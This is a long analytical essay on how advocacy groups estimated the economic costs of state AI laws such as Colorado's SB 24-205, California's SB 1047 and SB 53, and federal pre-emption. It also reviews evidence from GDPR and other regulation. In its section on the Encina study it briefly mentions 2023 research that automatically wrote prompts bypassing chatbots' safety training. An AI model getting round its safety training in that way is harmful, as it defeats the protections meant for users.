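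The estimates for AI developers rest on another set of assumptions, including percentages taken from a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of venture capital in Europe after the EU's privacy law took effect. The institute took REMI's forecast that Colorado's GDP would grow by $28 billion in 2026 and assumed $10,426 of venture capital for each $1 million of GDP growth, which gave $292 million of new investment. It then cut this by 17%, the study's lowest estimate of the fall in weekly deals, which removed about $50 million. Repeating the calculation for later years gave an estimate of 328 fewer jobs in 2030.

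The institute then replaced 17% with 39.6%, the fall in the average amount raised per deal, and the estimated job loss rose to 764. The percentage and the estimate both increased by a factor of 2.3, so the model did little more than multiply the assumed loss by a constant.

The institute reached 30,359 jobs by keeping the percentage at about 40% but applying it to the technology sector's contribution to the state's economic growth instead of to investment. Technology accounts for 20% of Colorado's GDP, so on the 2026 figures the base for the calculation rose from $292 million of investment to about $5.6 billion of output, 19 times as much. The estimated job loss became 40 times as large, and the institute didn't explain the rest of the increase. A study of venture capital deals can't support this step, because start-ups might raise 40% less per deal while established software companies, which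 make most of their money from customers, kept growing.

| What the Common Sense Institute assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Spending on HR technology rises by 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The technology sector's growth falls by 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
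| Production costs rise by 1% in six sectors | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The largest job figure is more than 120 times the smallest. The rows cover different groups of firms, so they don't estimate the same thing, but the large numbers all come from the broadest assumptions. The institute called the 764-job version "a more likely scenario" than the 328-job one. The only figure for developers in its list of key findings is 30,359. That list also changes "slower employment growth" to "job losses" and gives the loss of personal income as $8.9 billion, which is actually the figure for lost business sales. The personal income figure in the body of the study is $4.1 billion.

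### How the 1% became a projection

In November 2025 Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that the Common Sense Institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" because of Colorado's law. If the whole country suffered the same decline, they wrote, it could lose as many as 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030.

The institute had made no such projection. Its own six-sector estimate used a 1% rise in costs. The 1% fall in productivity appears where its study reviews other people's work. There the institute described Longe's result for Florida as "based solely on an empirical assumption of a 1% drop in productivity", then put the same drop into REMI to see what would happen "if this were to occur across Colorado".

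The number began as Longe's assumption about unnamed rules in Florida. The Common Sense Institute used it in a what-if calculation and labelled it correctly. Crenshaw and Richards then presented it as a finding about Colorado's law and applied it to the whole country. None of the three estimated SB 24-205's effect on productivity, but anyone who reads only the Chamber's article would think that researchers had.

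The institute tried to defend the 1% by saying that the IMF, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey put the productivity growth from AI at between 0.1% and 1.5%, so the assumption represented growth Colorado would miss out on. But those are estimates of everything AI might add. Even at the top of the range, a 1% loss would mean that Colorado gave up two thirds of the benefit of AI because of one law about discrimination in certain decisions, and at the bottom the loss would be ten times the benefit.

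Crenshaw and Richards gave a second national figure that is even harder to follow. They wrote, without showing a calculation, that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. It would be surprising if such a small change in investment eliminated so many jobs. The Common Sense Institute's venture capital scenario used 17%, or 0.17 as a decimal, so the 0.17% may be a mistake.

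Their article contains some evidence about how firms might react. When the Chamber asked small business owners about complying with rules like Colorado's and California's, a third said they would scale down their use of AI, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, particularly when a lobby is asking about regulation. Still, an economist could have used answers like these to estimate lost productivity, but the Chamber used a 1% figure taken from elsewhere.

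The Florida and national studies both assume a 1% productivity loss, but their estimates of lost GDP differ widely. The Chamber's national estimate for 2030 is $53.7 billion, about 0.15% of the $36.4 trillion GDP in the CBO forecast that CCIA reproduces. Longe estimates that Florida would lose 1.92% of its GDP in the same year, a share 13 times as large. Applied to the whole country, Longe's percentage would come to about $700 billion.

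| Study | Assumed input | Model | Jobs lost | GDP lost | GDP lost per job lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longe, Florida | Firms 1% less efficient, workers less productive | OG-USA | 54,100 (average, 2026–2035) | $38.1 billion a year, 1.94% | $704,000 |
| Common Sense Institute, Colorado | Costs up 1% in six sectors | REMI | About 40,000 in 2030 | Over $4 billion | About $100,000 |
| Crenshaw and Richards, United States | Productivity down 1% | REMI | Up to 713,000 by 2030 | $53.7 billion, 0.15% | $75,000 |

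The two models treat lower productivity differently. In OG-USA, a 1% loss of efficiency cuts GDP by about 1% because the same people and machines make less. Most people keep their jobs at lower pay, which is why Florida loses so much output for each job lost. In REMI, according to the Common Sense Institute, firms first hire more workers to maintain output, and the losses come later as business moves to more productive states. When the institute ran Longe's 1% loss through REMI, Colorado's results were positive in the early years, whereas Longe's job losses are largest in the first year.

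A national model run should also show a smaller percentage loss than a run for one state. Firms can move to Utah if only Colorado becomes less productive, but they would have to go abroad if every state had the same law. Longe cut workers' productivity on top of the 1%.

All this may still not account for a 13-fold gap, and the Chamber's two numbers don't fit together well. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 713,000 jobs is about 0.45% of them. If 0.45% fewer people worked and everyone else produced 1% less, GDP should fall by more than 1%, not 0.15%. Crenshaw and Richards may have applied the 1% to only part of the economy, or taken the jobs and GDP figures from different runs, but their article doesn't describe the method in enough detail to tell.

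### CCIA and the federal budget

CCIA published two estimates of how much pre-empting state AI rules would benefit the federal budget. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, wrote both within six months, while Congress was considering pre-emption. *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published in May, put the benefit at up to $269 billion over ten years. The November estimate was $600 billion.

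Each total combines procurement savings (the government pays its contractors less) with extra tax revenue from a larger economy. Between the two versions, procurement savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because CCIA lowered its estimate of AI's boost to worker productivity from 25% to 15%. The extra tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion.

The revenue figure more than doubled because CCIA changed its method, without any new evidence about what state AI laws do. In May it started from a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. It turned this into a flat $120 billion of extra GDP every year for ten years and assumed that the Treasury would collect 17% of it. The flat amount was too low for that projection, since faster growth would make the extra GDP larger each year. In November CCIA switched to a forecast from the Penn Wharton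 Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and let the gain build up. Extra GDP rose from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, about $3.2 trillion in all, and 17.3% of that is $561 billion.

A much larger problem is that the revenue part attributes AI's entire forecast effect on GDP to federal pre-emption. Penn Wharton forecasts that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication. Wagener's table adds all of that gain to CBO's baseline and labels the result GDP "with federal preemption". In effect, he assumed that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if state laws stayed in force.

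CBO's own forecast contradicts this. CBO made its February 2026 projections with state AI laws in place and no pre-emption statute, and they already include faster productivity growth as generative AI spreads. The projected gain of 1% by 2036 is about two thirds of Penn Wharton's figure for 2035.

Wagener defended his total as conservative because he used the lowest of the leading forecasts, which ranged from Penn Wharton's $660 billion a year by 2035 up to $5.3 trillion. That makes his estimate of AI's contribution conservative, but he credited 100% of that contribution to pre-emption, the most favorable assumption possible for his case.

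The procurement estimate is more reasonable because it assumes a limited effect. CCIA assumed that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among professional services firms by 20%, and multiplied this by the 15% productivity boost to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. It gave no source for the 20%, and the calculation works only if that means 20 percentage points of the workforce. If adoption rose by a fifth from 40%, only another 8% of workers would be using AI, and the saving would be about $16 billion. Either saving would also require contractors to pass all their savings on to the government.

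The revenue calculation can be rerun with the limited effect that CCIA itself assumed for procurement. Pre-emption would produce $112 billion in extra revenue if it increased AI's economic gain by 20%, and $28 billion if it increased the gain by 5%.

| Share of AI's projected gain that pre-emption adds | Revenue, 2026–2035 | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for revenue, as CCIA assumed | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
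| 20% | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| 5% | $28 billion | $10 billion | $38 billion |

Nobody has measured the right percentage, so 20% and 5% are illustrations. CCIA suggested that its $600 billion could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen. The cheque would be about $630 at 20% and about $160 at 5%.

Even these totals assume that the Treasury collects a fixed 17.3% of any extra GDP. In modelling by a team at Yale, covered in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes if AI gives growth only a slow boost. It rises by $216 billion if GDP grows by 3.3% a year and workers' share of income falls. The tax system takes more from wages than from profits, so growth that mainly benefits owners brings in less revenue per dollar. CCIA used its lowest forecast of AI growth, which is closer to the slow case.

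The official budget estimate for one pre-emption measure is very different from CCIA's. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Budget Reconciliation Title Section-by-Section* describes the version of the moratorium that senators were considering in June 2025. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure would have had to pause enforcement of their AI laws for ten years. CBO's preliminary estimate was that the section would increase federal spending by $500 million over ten years, and the committee listed no savings.

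American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) explains that CBO's usual scores leave out a bill's effects on the wider economy. CCIA's whole argument is about those effects, so the score doesn't refute it. The $500 million is just the money that the section handed out.

A large official saving would have helped the moratorium's supporters, because the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of a budget bill if their effect on the budget is only incidental. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, objected that the House had attached its ban on state AI laws to a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department's own computer systems, and that nobody could seriously call the ban a necessary condition of that spending. Staff for the committee's Democrats told Axios (2025) that the Senate's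 version got through because its parts had CBO scores with a small budgetary impact. CCIA had asked in May for its $269 billion to count in fiscal impact scores, but the score the committee published includes none of it.

Some of CCIA's reasoning about state laws is plausible. A software company that must write different contract terms for each state will probably launch some features later, and fear of a lawsuit in one state could keep a product out of others. It's less clear how large these effects are. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and warned that more would follow until AI adoption slowed "to a crawl". But the Common Sense Institute pointed out that many state AI laws deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes, illicit images and music copyright. A ban on fake sexual images in one state doesn't require an accounting firm to build a separate product there.

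Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* goes further and argues that complaints about a patchwork are unconvincing, since nearly every other consumer-facing industry copes with local rules. This is a good answer to the claim that AI adoption would nearly stop, but a weaker one to the claim that differing rules raise costs, because the car industry might also have been cheaper to run under one set of rules.

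Congress didn't pass the measure behind either estimate. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the Senate removed the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, and that the attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, the subject of CCIA's $600 billion estimate, also failed. CCIA's estimate would have fit poorly with the later House draft described in the same article, even if that draft had passed. The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models for three years but left alone state laws on how people use AI, while CCIA's gains come mostly from wider use over ten years.

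### What these models are good for

A model like REMI is useful when somebody has measured the cost first. If Colorado's employers had reported that a year of complying with SB 24-205 cost them $300 million, REMI could have reasonably estimated which other industries would suffer and how many jobs were involved. It can also help an economist work out how big a loss would have to be to outweigh a law's benefits. The four studies instead give legislators results that depend almost entirely on a number the authors picked.

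It isn't difficult to do better than picking 1%. For a law that discourages people from using AI, a rough version would be:

productivity loss = share of work the law affects × fall in AI use in that work × gain from AI in that work

With CCIA's figure of 15% for the gain from AI, a law that affects a tenth of all work and cuts AI use there by 20 percentage points would cause a 0.3% loss. For the loss to reach 1%, firms would have to stop using AI in about 7% of all the work in the state. Analysts would still have to guess these inputs at first, but they could eventually check them against surveys and company records.

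SB 53 and similar frontier AI rules would need a different calculation, because they put no duties on a Florida lawyer or a Denver bank that uses AI. Such a rule could affect these users only by making models arrive later, cost more or do less. Suppose a frontier rule delayed all AI progress by one month. If AI adds 0.1% a year to output, as CBO expects, annual output would be about 0.008% lower than without the delay, or $2.6 billion a year at 2026's GDP. If AI adds 1.5% a year, roughly Goldman's pace, the loss would be about $39 billion a year. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy therefore has good reason to worry about even a short delay, but they would first have to show that the rule causes one.

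Supporters of regulation could use the same trick. They could assume that safety rules make people trust AI more and that this trust makes businesses 1% more efficient, then use OG-USA to calculate a gain for Florida of tens of billions of dollars a year. The modelling would be as sound as Longe's, but the conclusion would be just as weak because the efficiency gain was assumed.

None of the four works as a forecast. Longe's is too vague to test because he named no law. The other three depended on conditions that were not met. Congress never enacted the pre-emption in CCIA's forecast, no federal law imposed Colorado's requirements on the whole country, and Colorado repealed SB 24-205 before it took effect.

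## What privacy law and other past regulation did to innovation

Critics of AI rules have better evidence than models that assume a loss. Economists have studied several older laws that took effect, mostly by comparing firms that had to obey them with firms that didn't, and most of the results support the critics.

The law researchers have studied most is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It requires firms to have a legal ground for using personal data, keep the data secure, and let people see, correct and delete what firms hold about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

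The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose European start-ups sign 5% fewer funding deals after the law while American ones sign 10% more. If deals in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the law, it left Europe with about 14% fewer deals than it would have had. The estimate is unreliable if the two groups would have diverged anyway.

### Funding for start-ups

The best-known finding is about venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals in 24 EU countries with deals in American states. Relative to the US, European ventures signed 17.6% fewer deals a week once the GDPR applied and raised 39.6% less in the average deal. Its rough estimate of the jobs lost at young ventures ranged from 3,604 to 29,819. The Common Sense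 Institute's venture capital percentages for Colorado match those in this first draft of the paper, which had only about four months of data from after the law took effect.

The economists later added more years of data. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), found much larger effects after enforcement began in 2018 than after the EU adopted the law in 2016. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separated deals by where the lead investor came from.

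| Version | Period covered | What fell in the EU relative to the US | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2018 | July 2017 to September 2018 | Deals per week | 17.6% |
| Journal version, 2021 | January 2014 to April 2019 | Deals per month | 26.1% |
| Later paper, 2025 | January 2014 to December 2019 | Deals per month led by an investor from across the Atlantic | 20.6% |
| Later paper, 2025 | January 2014 to December 2019 | Deals per month led by a local investor | 13.0% (weakly significant) |

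Venture deals fell most where one would expect a privacy law to hurt. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports, from the journal version of the study, that deals fell by about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data, by 30.3% for ventures up to three years old, and by 34% at the earliest funding stage. Ventures selling to consumers lost more than those selling to businesses. This pattern makes it harder to attribute the whole fall to something unrelated, such as a weak European economy.

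In the 2025 paper, deals involving American investors fell by up to 26% during the first ten months and were still about 15% down at the end of 2019, a year and a half after enforcement began. American investors had partly adapted by joining deals led by a European investor. The data stop just before the pandemic, so they don't show whether the remaining gap closed. The paper estimates the lost American-backed investment at more than $1.58 billion a year, but that estimate is also only weakly significant.

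The main doubt about a figure like 26% is that the European and American groups aren't independent. An American investor who gives up on a Berlin start-up may fund one in Boston instead. If Europe and America each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, the count would become 90 to 110. The method would show a fall of 18%, although Europe had lost only 10% of its deals. The journal version found a similar drop when it compared Europe with the rest of the world, so an American boom can't be the whole explanation. But some of the diverted money could have gone to those other countries too.

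Funding is also only a step towards innovation. If investors dropped their least promising deals first, a drop of a quarter in deals would reduce the number of successful companies by less than a quarter. Jia and colleagues could not follow the ventures to a sale or stock market listing because of the pandemic. Two of the researchers disclosed support from a group called Data Catalyst.

### Apps that disappeared

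*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, which the paper attributes to the GDPR, and launches of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, the paper estimates that the GDPR cut both app use and consumer surplus (what apps are worth to their users beyond the price) by about a third in the long run.

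This study has a weaker design than the venture capital studies. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that it had no control group of apps unaffected by the law and concluded that it probably overestimated the exits. If Google had removed abandoned apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after comparison would attribute those exits to the GDPR. A good control group is hard to find because even an app from Texas has to comply if it serves users in Europe.

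Many of the apps that vanished may have had hardly any users. The fall in launches is more worrying, because nobody knows beforehand which apps will become popular, so halving launches probably removes some hits too. Still, the estimate that users lost a third of their benefit holds only if the GDPR caused the fall in launches. It also leaves out what users gained in privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive.

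### What compliance did to firms' costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider, which rents out storage and computing power over the internet. The paper compares European and American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of storage and computing power before the GDPR. It leaves out multinationals, which may have had to follow the GDPR for only some of their data.

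In the second year after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored about 23% less data than the comparison implied and did about 14% less computing (the unconverted log changes are about 26% and 15%). The effect on storage had doubled since the first year, while the effect on venture deals had faded. Manufacturers cut storage more than software firms did, perhaps because data mattered less to their products.

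Firms could have moved data to another provider or to their own machines, where the researchers couldn't see it. But the results were similar for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which seldom have their own servers, so such moves probably explain little of the drop. A larger limitation is that firms can store less data without inventing less. The law was partly meant to discourage firms from collecting personal data they don't need.

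To turn the drop into a cost, the authors estimated how much dearer data would have to become for firms to cut back that far. The answer was 22%. They then followed that increase through a firm's accounts:

- Data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing combined, so the cost of the two together rose by 3.9%.
- Data and computing are in turn a small part of all production costs. Those rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing.

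That comes to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in these industries. The estimate covers only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data. It excludes mostly fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and any effects on innovation. Larger firms saw smaller increases in the cost of data, which supports the complaint that regulation favours them.

### French firms with 49 employees

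Only one of these studies measured inventions, and it examined French labour regulation rather than privacy law. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on extra labour obligations, such as setting up a works council. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) looked at how firms behave as they approach that number. According to Khodr's *Regulation and Innovation*, the study covered 182,347 firms and its main measure was growth in patent applications.

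The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Stronger evidence comes from sudden rises in demand for a firm's products. Firms usually respond by innovating more, but those just under the threshold respond much less. A firm with 48 workers that develops a better product may need to hire five more people to make it, and the obligations that follow reduce what the firm gains from innovating.

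Aghion and colleagues fitted these patterns into a model of the whole economy and estimated that the rules lowered French innovation by about 5.4%. Four-fifths of that drop came from each firm innovating less, and the rest from fewer new firms and too many small ones. The evidence near the threshold is solid because firms with 40 employees are a natural comparison for firms with 48. The 5.4% is less certain because it also depends on how the model treats firms far from the threshold. The estimate also measures innovation by patents, which miss many improvements that firms never try to patent.

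VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* concludes that ordinary estimates of regulatory cost are too low when they ignore effects on innovation. This applies to the bottom-up estimates for the AI Act, which count hours and fees but not the products that firms decide not to develop.

All the harm was to incremental innovation, or small improvements to existing technology. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm willing to cross the employee threshold will aim for a major innovation, because a small improvement would leave it with only 52 employees and all the new obligations.

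### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The closest case of a regulator restricting an AI product came under the GDPR. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

After Italy blocked ChatGPT, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered, while interest in tools to bypass it rose. The next version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced Italians briefly produced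 more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% figure is unreliable because the results changed so much with the larger sample.

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied share prices during Italy's four-week suspension of ChatGPT. Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less than those with less exposure. That gap seems too large for the suspension alone to explain, since it was short and many people could still reach the chatbot. Investors may have feared a longer ban, or other news may have affected the same companies in those weeks.

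All three papers concern customers who lost a tool. They suggest that taking an AI product away leaves at least some users worse off, but they don't measure whether OpenAI or its competitors developed anything more slowly.

### Evidence that rules can help

The main opposing theory is the Porter hypothesis. The business economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt firms to innovate. For example, a factory that has to pay for its waste might redesign its process and find that it wastes less raw material. In the weak version of the hypothesis, rules cause some extra innovation, and in the strong version, that innovation saves the firm more than it spends on compliance.

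Jaffe and Palmer tested the Porter hypothesis on American manufacturing in 1997. They found that industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but that patent applications, their measure of inventive output, showed little relation to those costs. Jia and colleagues cite the second result. Firms may have spent more on research without inventing more, or may have spent the extra money on meeting the rules. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, a 2013 review by Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, found fairly clear support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation spurs innovation, and mixed results for the strong version, that it also improves firms' business performance.

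The weak version is compatible with the critics' argument. A firm that invents a cleaner furnace because it has to may have given up work on a better product to do so, and the patent count would include only the furnace.

Rules can also create demand by making buyers less afraid. In the 1880s Germany and other European countries banned American pork because of a parasite. Congress set up federal inspection of meat for export in 1890 and 1891, and Germany lifted its ban in 1891. American packers couldn't have won these new customers by promising to be careful, because German buyers had no way to check. The example is convincing, but it is only one, and the rule increased demand by removing a foreign ban.

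Some evidence suggests that privacy protections can help advertisers. In a randomised experiment by Tucker (2014), which Jia and colleagues describe, people clicked more often on personalised advertisements once they had more control over their data. Demirer and colleagues list two studies that found the GDPR benefited advertisers, by raising the average value of data and making targeting more accurate, and one that found no short-term effect on internet infrastructure. Most of the other studies on their list found losses, including fewer page views, less online revenue and a more concentrated advertising market.

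The evidence that broad regulation has reduced some kinds of innovation is considerably stronger than the evidence that it has made up for the loss by increasing demand. The GDPR studies cover tens of thousands of firms and deals, and most have a comparison group. People cite the examples of safety rules increasing demand because those cases turned out well.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI rules

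*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) says it is "difficult to generalize the results", even to California's privacy law, which lets firms collect data unless the customer objects.

The GDPR evidence is much harder to apply to SB 53. The GDPR affected more than 20 million firms and applies to firms of any size, according to slides by Jiménez Hernández, while SB 53's main duties apply to a few very large developers. If ten of every thousand AI funding deals went to such developers, and the law stopped a quarter of them, the total number of deals would fall by 0.25%, not 26%.

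Regulation's effect on the largest companies matters more if investment is measured in dollars rather than deals. Half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital that California's companies attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, so if those two raised a quarter less, the state's total would fall by an eighth. But the GDPR gives little reason to expect them to lose that much. Its effect on investment was strongest among young ventures at their first funding stage, and among investors too far away to judge the legal risk. Investors who put billions of dollars into OpenAI can afford legal advice on SB 53.

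A safety framework is mostly a fixed cost, like a data protection officer under the GDPR. The GDPR imposed that kind of cost on start-ups as well as large companies. SB 53's revenue threshold spares start-ups most of this cost, but the EU's chapter on general-purpose models has no such threshold, so it is closer to the GDPR.

**Legal uncertainty** is probably the GDPR problem most relevant to AI safety regulation. The GDPR tells firms to take "appropriate" measures without saying which, and investors seem to have reacted to that as much as to the known costs. In the 2025 paper, venture deals with a lead investor from across the Atlantic fell by about 15% even for companies that didn't centre on data, compared with 25% for data-related ventures. SB 1047 would have raised the same problem by forbidding the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. SB 53 creates less uncertainty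 because developers write their own framework and then have to follow it. Its maximum fine is also lower, at $1 million per violation, while the top GDPR fine for a company with $500 million in revenue is at least $20 million.

Uncertainty about a law can also affect firms that have no duties under it. In May 2018 many start-ups were waiting to see how Google, Apple and Facebook would change their terms, because their own products ran on those platforms. Similarly, a start-up of any size that builds on a frontier model has to adjust if the model's developer responds to a safety law by restricting what customers may do with it.

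Delay depends on whether a regulator can hold a product back. The Italian authority could, and SB 1047 might have had the same effect in California, but SB 53 gives nobody that power. Neither the GDPR nor the Italian case can be used to estimate how AI-specific laws have affected the pace of releases.

A central effect of the GDPR was to make data more expensive, so firms used less of it. AI safety laws mostly don't have this effect. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer would be a tax or cap on training compute, which none of the American laws contains. The EU's AI Act comes a little closer by requiring a copyright policy and a summary of training data. AI developers that handle Europeans' personal data must also obey the GDPR, as OpenAI found in Italy, but that burden comes from privacy law.

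The French study is relevant because frontier rules also have thresholds. A developer can keep a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under the American limit, much as a French firm stops at 49 employees. Because so few developers are near the limit, this would be hard to detect and may be rare.

Supporters of AI safety regulation can't rely on the finding that radical innovation survived in France. The French obligations depend on how many people a firm employs, not on how novel its product is. Frontier AI rules apply to the largest and usually most advanced models, so any harm could fall on the kind of innovation that the French rules spared.

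The same test applies to the evidence for benefits. American pork gained buyers because an inspector vouched for each shipment. SB 53 makes developers publish what they do about risk, but nobody certifies the model, so a hospital with safety concerns learns less from these disclosures than a German importer learned from the inspector's stamp. The independent audits in Illinois might increase demand more, if customers trust the auditors.

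The GDPR is a better guide to automated-decision laws such as Colorado's SB 24-205. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR, which covers almost everything a firm does with personal data, raised variable costs by 0.62% in the most affected industry. That is less than the 1% rise in production costs that the Common Sense Institute assumed. Fixed costs would add to the 0.62%, and could add a lot for a small lender.

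## Predictions that AI firms would leave an American state

A state can lose AI companies while the industry as a whole keeps growing. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin continues its research, but takes its payroll to Texas and leaves California with less tax revenue. In the summer of 2024, opponents of SB 1047 predicted such losses for California, and critics of Colorado's law have since pointed to a large company that left Denver.

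### The Encina study

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a short slide deck dated 12 August 2024, makes the boldest forecast. It concludes that SB 1047, then still before the legislature, will cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state.

The deck doesn't name a client. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a non-profit research group affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), published it. CalChamber led a coalition of business groups against the bill, and its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* promoted the findings without mentioning who had paid for them. CalChamber or its foundation seems the most likely funder, but neither has confirmed this in these documents.

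The conclusion is much firmer than the argument for it. Encina wrote in the body of the deck that SB 1047 "could create uncertainty" for established companies and that moving to another state "could be attractive" to them, but in the key findings it wrote that companies "will" close or leave. To support the firmer claim, Encina would have needed to estimate how many companies the bill covered, what it would cost each of them, what a move would cost, and how much of the burden a move would remove, but it estimated none of these. It said the loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was so young, which is a fair point but also a reason to doubt that anyone could know the loss would be substantial.

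Encina offered three reasons why companies would feel uncertain, two of them taken from a Q&A by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. One was that nobody knew whether the $100 million training-cost threshold included expenses such as researchers' salaries or earlier training runs that had failed. This would have mattered to a company spending about $80 million, but a start-up spending $2 million would have been under the threshold whichever expenses were counted.

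Andreessen Horowitz also argued that as computing power grew, start-ups' models would cross the bill's compute threshold. But the bill had a cost threshold too, which would have excluded a start-up's model if the start-up could perform 10^26 operations for $10 million. The argument is stronger for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model.

The third reason is better. In 2023 researchers found an automated way to write prompts that bypassed the safety training of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other models. If every model has such weaknesses, a developer might never be able to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. That would have been a serious problem with SB 1047, but a developer in Texas would have faced it too when releasing a model to Californians. It is a reason to delay a release or keep a model out of California, but a poor reason to move between San Francisco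 and Texas.

Most of the deck describes how big California's AI industry is, and some of it measures something much broader. Encina reported 111,259 jobs, with average pay of $215,968, in "one AI-related industry". Its source was a federal category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which leaves out only nanotechnology and biotechnology. OpenAI and Anthropic are in it, according to Encina, but so is a laboratory that tests jet engines. California had 20.6% of the country's jobs in this category in 2023, yet it was home to 32 of the 50 AI start-ups that Forbes considered most promising in the world. That gap suggests that most of the 111,259 people did not work on AI. (Encina also printed the category's code in two ways, 541715 and 514715. The first is right.)

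Encina used the same category to estimate that $1.86 billion a year in income tax was at risk. It treated all the workers as single people and used the state's tax calculator, which comes to about $16,700 each. California would therefore lose $1.86 billion only if every laboratory in the category closed, including the jet engine laboratory. If a tenth of the workers were in AI and a quarter of those left, the loss would be about $46 million. The true figure could be several times higher because AI researchers earn more than the average, but Encina gave readers no way to calculate it.

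Encina also wrote that California's revenue from capital gains taxes had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The increase is actually 132%, but CalChamber repeated the 32% in its article. The error understated the growth that Encina wanted to emphasise, so it looks careless rather than deliberate, but it suggests that nobody checked the numbers very closely. As Encina acknowledged, AI companies accounted for only part of this revenue, which includes tax on the sale of any kind of share.

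### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill nine days later in a letter to Senator Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead California's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) described this as a claim that companies would leave, which is how people usually remember it.

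In its letter, OpenAI itself predicted only that people would leave. On companies, it relied on Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, who had written to Wiener two weeks earlier that there was "a real risk" of companies incorporating elsewhere or not releasing models in California. OpenAI did not say that it would leave.

A company can incorporate in another state without moving any jobs. Palantir, the software company discussed below, is a Delaware corporation that had its headquarters in California, then Colorado and now Florida. Withholding a model from California would hurt users there but wouldn't move the developer's offices. Only the departure of engineers and founders would have done the kind of damage that Encina described, and OpenAI didn't say how many would leave or when.

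*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, called the threat of prosecution for perjury "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Brice reported that by 26 August Wiener had amended the bill so that lying to the state would bring a civil penalty instead of a criminal one. The amendment removed that reason for leaving before the bill reached the governor, although the group had many other objections.

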